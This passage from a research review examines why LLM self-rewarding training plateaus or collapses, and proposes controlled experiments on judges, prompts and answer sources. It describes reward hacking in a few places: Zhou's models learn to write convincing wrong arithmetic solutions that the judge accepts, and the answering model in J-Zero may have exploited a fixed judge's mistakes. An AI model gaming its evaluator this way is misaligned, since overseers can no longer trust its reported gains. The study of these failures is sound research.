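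He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, found a similar rise and fall on reasoning problems when they rewarded a model for its confidence or for agreement among its answers. Every method they tried eventually made the model worse, and the timing depended mainly on the starting model rather than on the training settings, though training on small datasets avoided the collapse. They excluded general self-rewarding methods such as that of Yuan and colleagues, so their results are only indirect evidence about chat training with a prompted judge.

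The gap measurements by Song and colleagues are also consistent with decline. When Qwen-1.5 14B judged its answers directly, keeping only the top-rated fifth lowered accuracy by 5.6 points. Training on those answers would probably have made the model worse from the first round, much as happened to Llama 2 in CREAM's self-scored runs. In the equations by Sun and colleagues, the curves can only flatten, because the equations track confidence instead of accuracy.

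A decline is therefore compatible with both explanations. Wrong labels can cause one, but so can a model that follows its own preferences exactly.

### What can move the limit

The data-processing inequality applies only while no new information enters the training loop. A program's output is new information if the model couldn't reliably predict it, and so is a document the model hasn't learned from. Executing code and writing questions grounded in such documents can therefore raise the limit, at least on tasks where the added information is relevant to whether an answer is good.

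He et al. found that models kept improving with training when the reward came from a check much easier than producing the answer, though they call this evidence preliminary. They also describe methods that hide part of an existing text and reward the model for predicting it, so ordinary documents can be used as a source of rewards.

Sun and colleagues gave models a limited amount of verification from another model at different points in training, and the timing made little difference to the final result. This suggests that a model can still learn from better feedback after it levels off.

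Better judging can also raise the plateau without outside answers. In Zhou's arithmetic experiments, where models learned to write convincing wrong solutions, the judge still accepted 71.9% of wrong answers when told to recompute the result. It accepted only 1.2% when it had to commit to its own answer first, with the proposed solution still in view. The judge could evidently work out many of the answers, but the original procedure didn't use this ability. When the judge solved the problem independently during training, it also continued to reject wrong answers as the model changed. This prevented the false gains, but it doesn't show that true accuracy would keep rising.

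A judge provides little preference signal if it gives almost everything full marks. In *Correct Is Not Enough* (2026), Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct graded reasoning for programming tasks and gave 573 of 600 samples the top score. Accuracy on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, rose from 68.90% to 72.56% after training with a reward model that had been trained to apply the same rubric, but fell to 67.07% after training with the prompted judge. The gap between the two runs was nine problems, and only three on a stricter version of the test, so the result is suggestive at best. Both runs also used rewards from running the code.

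### Experiments that would separate the explanations

The clearest test would take one model that has leveled off and continue training several copies of it, each with one change to the training. Another copy should continue with no change, because improvement sometimes speeds up again under ordinary training.

| Change at the plateau | What stays the same | What renewed gains would suggest |
|---|---|---|
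| The model judges more carefully, with repeated grades or by solving the problem first | Prompts and sampled answers | The old way of judging lost information the model had |
| Correct answers or careful human rankings replace the model's judgments | Prompts and sampled answers | The answers still differed in quality, but the model's labels didn't capture it |
| New or harder prompts | Judge and source of answers | The old prompts no longer produced useful pairs |
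| Rejected answers from an older model | Prompts and judge | The chosen and rejected answers had become too alike |
| Some candidate answers from a stronger model | Prompts and judge | The model could recognize better answers than it could write |

If more careful self-judging, new prompts or older rejected answers restarted the gains, the plateau was not a limit on what the model could teach itself. If only human rankings or a stronger model's answers restarted them, such a limit would be much more plausible, though some other way of using the model's own judgment might have worked.

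Before any further training, researchers could use questions with known answers to test whether a model at its plateau is limited by its judging or by the answers it generates. Suppose a single answer from the model is right 70% of the time, the answer it picks from eight attempts is right 71% of the time, and at least one of the eight is right on 88% of questions. A perfect judge could then raise accuracy by 18 points, while the model's own judging adds only one. If at least one answer were right on just 72% of questions, even a perfect judge could add only two points, and the model would need different prompts or another source of answers.

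The test would need more prompts than usual. With a win rate near 20% on AlpacaEval's 805 prompts, the standard error of the difference between two models is up to 2 points. Reliably detecting a 2-point gain would take about 6,300 prompts if the models' errors were independent, and fewer if the models tended to do well or badly on the same prompts. Each change would also need several training runs, because a single run can't show how much of the result is due to chance.

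Song and colleagues ran a small version of the judge experiment, but from the start of training. Repeated self-improvement usually made a large sample of answers from Qwen-1.5 7B less likely to include a correct one. Using correct labels to judge the answers prevented this loss, but using Qwen-1.5 72B as the judge did not. They attribute the difference to wrong answers that the larger model accepted and the smaller one then learned to repeat.

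*J-Zero* comes closest to testing the judge's role over a long run. One copy of Qwen3 4B writes tasks, another answers them, and a separate 8-billion-parameter reward model judges the answers. The paper compares keeping the reward model fixed with continuing to train it. The two versions performed similarly for three rounds. After that, the version with the fixed reward model leveled off, while the other improved through round ten.

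| | Before training | Fixed judge | Judge that keeps training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average on tasks with checkable answers | 44.91 | 52.72 | 54.38 |
| Average on open-ended tasks | 9.58 | 16.37 | 20.81 |

The judge's new training pairs were labeled by how each answer was produced, not by the judge's own scores. In some pairs, the model trained to answer tasks produced the chosen answer, and the model trained to write tasks produced the rejected one. In others, the chosen answer came from splitting a task into parts and combining the solutions, and the rejected one was a direct attempt.

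Claude Opus 4.8, as an outside grader, preferred the combined answer in 21.1% of decided comparisons in round one. That share stayed below half until round four and later reached 70% to 80%. The fixed-judge version fell behind about when these labels became mostly correct, which fits the idea that better judging sustained the gains.

The researchers conclude that the answering model had improved as far as the fixed judge allowed. The model may instead have learned to exploit that judge's mistakes, which would be harder with a judge that keeps changing. But when a model judges itself, the training target changes along with the model, so a fixed judge may be more stable even if it is weaker (*What Is Missing*, 2026).

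*J-Zero* shows that training the judge can prevent a plateau, but not that a self-rewarding model could prevent one on its own. Its judge began as an off-the-shelf reward model, which brought in outside information about good answers. The experiment also changed the judge from the first round rather than at the plateau. No published work seems to have changed the judge, the prompts and the source of answers one at a time in a self-rewarding model that had already leveled off.
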